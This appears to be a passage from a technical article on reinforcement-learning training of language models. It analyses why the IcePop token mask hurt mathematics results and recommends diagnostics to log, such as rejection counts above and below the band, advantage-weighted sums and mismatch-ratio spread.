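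A loss of six or seven points is harder to explain if the mask used the mismatch ratio. On the dense model that Yu and colleagues measured, only 0.003% of the gaps in log-probability exceeded 0.5, and IcePop rejects a token only when the gap is at least 0.69. If the Qwen3.5 engines agreed about as well, the mask would have rejected almost no tokens. The drift explanation therefore seems more likely. IcePop's rejected share would have settled the question, but Zhang and colleagues chart that share only for the whole-response filters.

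Neither choice of ratio explains why the same mask helped with programming. Every filter improved on the unmasked run in programming, possibly because that run was unstable and almost any restriction on stale data helped. In mathematics, the whole-response filters also beat the unmasked run, and only IcePop did worse. Removing single tokens may have done specific damage on long mathematical arguments, or this one setting may have suited the programming data better, but no experiment tested either possibility.

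Selecting checkpoints by benchmark score hides any collapse that follows a run's peak, so the unmasked mathematics runs may have been less stable than their scores suggest. The reported evaluation with three random seeds measures variation in a model's answers, but not necessarily variation between training runs.

These results suggest that it is risky to copy IcePop's bounds into a run where most of the ratio comes from policy drift. They don't contradict IcePop's successes on mixture-of-experts models with one update per batch.

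### What to log during a run

The total share of tokens rejected is not a reliable warning on its own. It rose when IcePop's asynchronous run became unstable, but it fell in Guo and colleagues' run while the engines diverged. A few breakdowns of this share take almost no extra computation, because the trainer already has each token's two probabilities and advantage.

**Rejections below and above the band** should be counted separately, because a rejection above the band removes far more of the trainer's probability than one below it. They also indicate different faults. Many rejections below the band mean that the rollout engine is producing text to which the trainer assigns low probability, as in LongCat-Next. Rejections above it mean that the mask is discarding tokens the rollout engine already samples too rarely.

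**Grouping tokens by probability** shows whether the filter is turning into a penalty on rare tokens. Dong and colleagues grouped tokens by trainer probability and found that the ratios of low-probability tokens varied the most and drifted downwards during training. A trainer can log the rejected share and the average ratio for a few groups, with one boundary at 0.1 to match their experiment. The average ratio is most useful for groups above 0.5. A lower bound of 0.5 on the ratio can never reject a token there, so the rejected share will miss most of the disagreement between trainer and sampler.

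**The sign of the advantage** shows whether the mask is changing the balance between right and wrong answers. Dong and colleagues track the sum of $\hat A_t(\phi_t-1)$ over the tokens in a step. For a mask, this is minus the sum of the rejected tokens' advantages. In the earlier group, tokens in the two correct responses have an advantage of 1.73, and tokens in the six wrong ones have −0.58. If the filter rejects 20 tokens from the correct responses and 60 from the wrong ones, the rejected tokens' advantages sum to about zero. If it rejects 40 and 60, they sum to about 34, so the update loses much more reinforcement of correct responses than penalty on wrong ones. In a single step this may be chance, but if the sum keeps the same sign over many steps, the mask is introducing the kind of persistent bias that made the disagreement grow.

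**The largest disagreement** is worth logging alongside the mean. LongCat-Next's bad token hardly changes the mean, but it raises the largest difference in probability to 0.39. The largest ratio is also worth logging because it identifies different tokens. A rare token can have a ratio of 50 with a probability difference of only 0.05, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.56, which is not extreme. The maximum over a whole batch is noisy, so counting the responses with at least one difference above a fixed limit, such as LongCat-Next's 0.4, gives a smoother curve.

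All of these measurements should include the rejected tokens, because averages computed after the mask removes the worst tokens make the engines appear to agree better than they do. Where the system can recompute the old probabilities, the logs should also record the mismatch ratio separately from the update ratio, because a comparison of trainer probabilities alone can look normal while the reward falls, as it did in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*.

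The spread of the mismatch ratio may give the earliest warning of collapse. In Dong and colleagues' runs, it rose noticeably while entropy and gradient size still looked normal, and all three were abnormal by the time training collapsed. In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that volatile ratios and sudden bursts of PPO clipping also consistently preceded collapse, and they trace both to changes in expert routing between updates.

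Some recipes, such as that of *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, skip an update when no token passes the mask. They need to log the number of skipped updates, because otherwise the log won't show the run's worst mini-batches.
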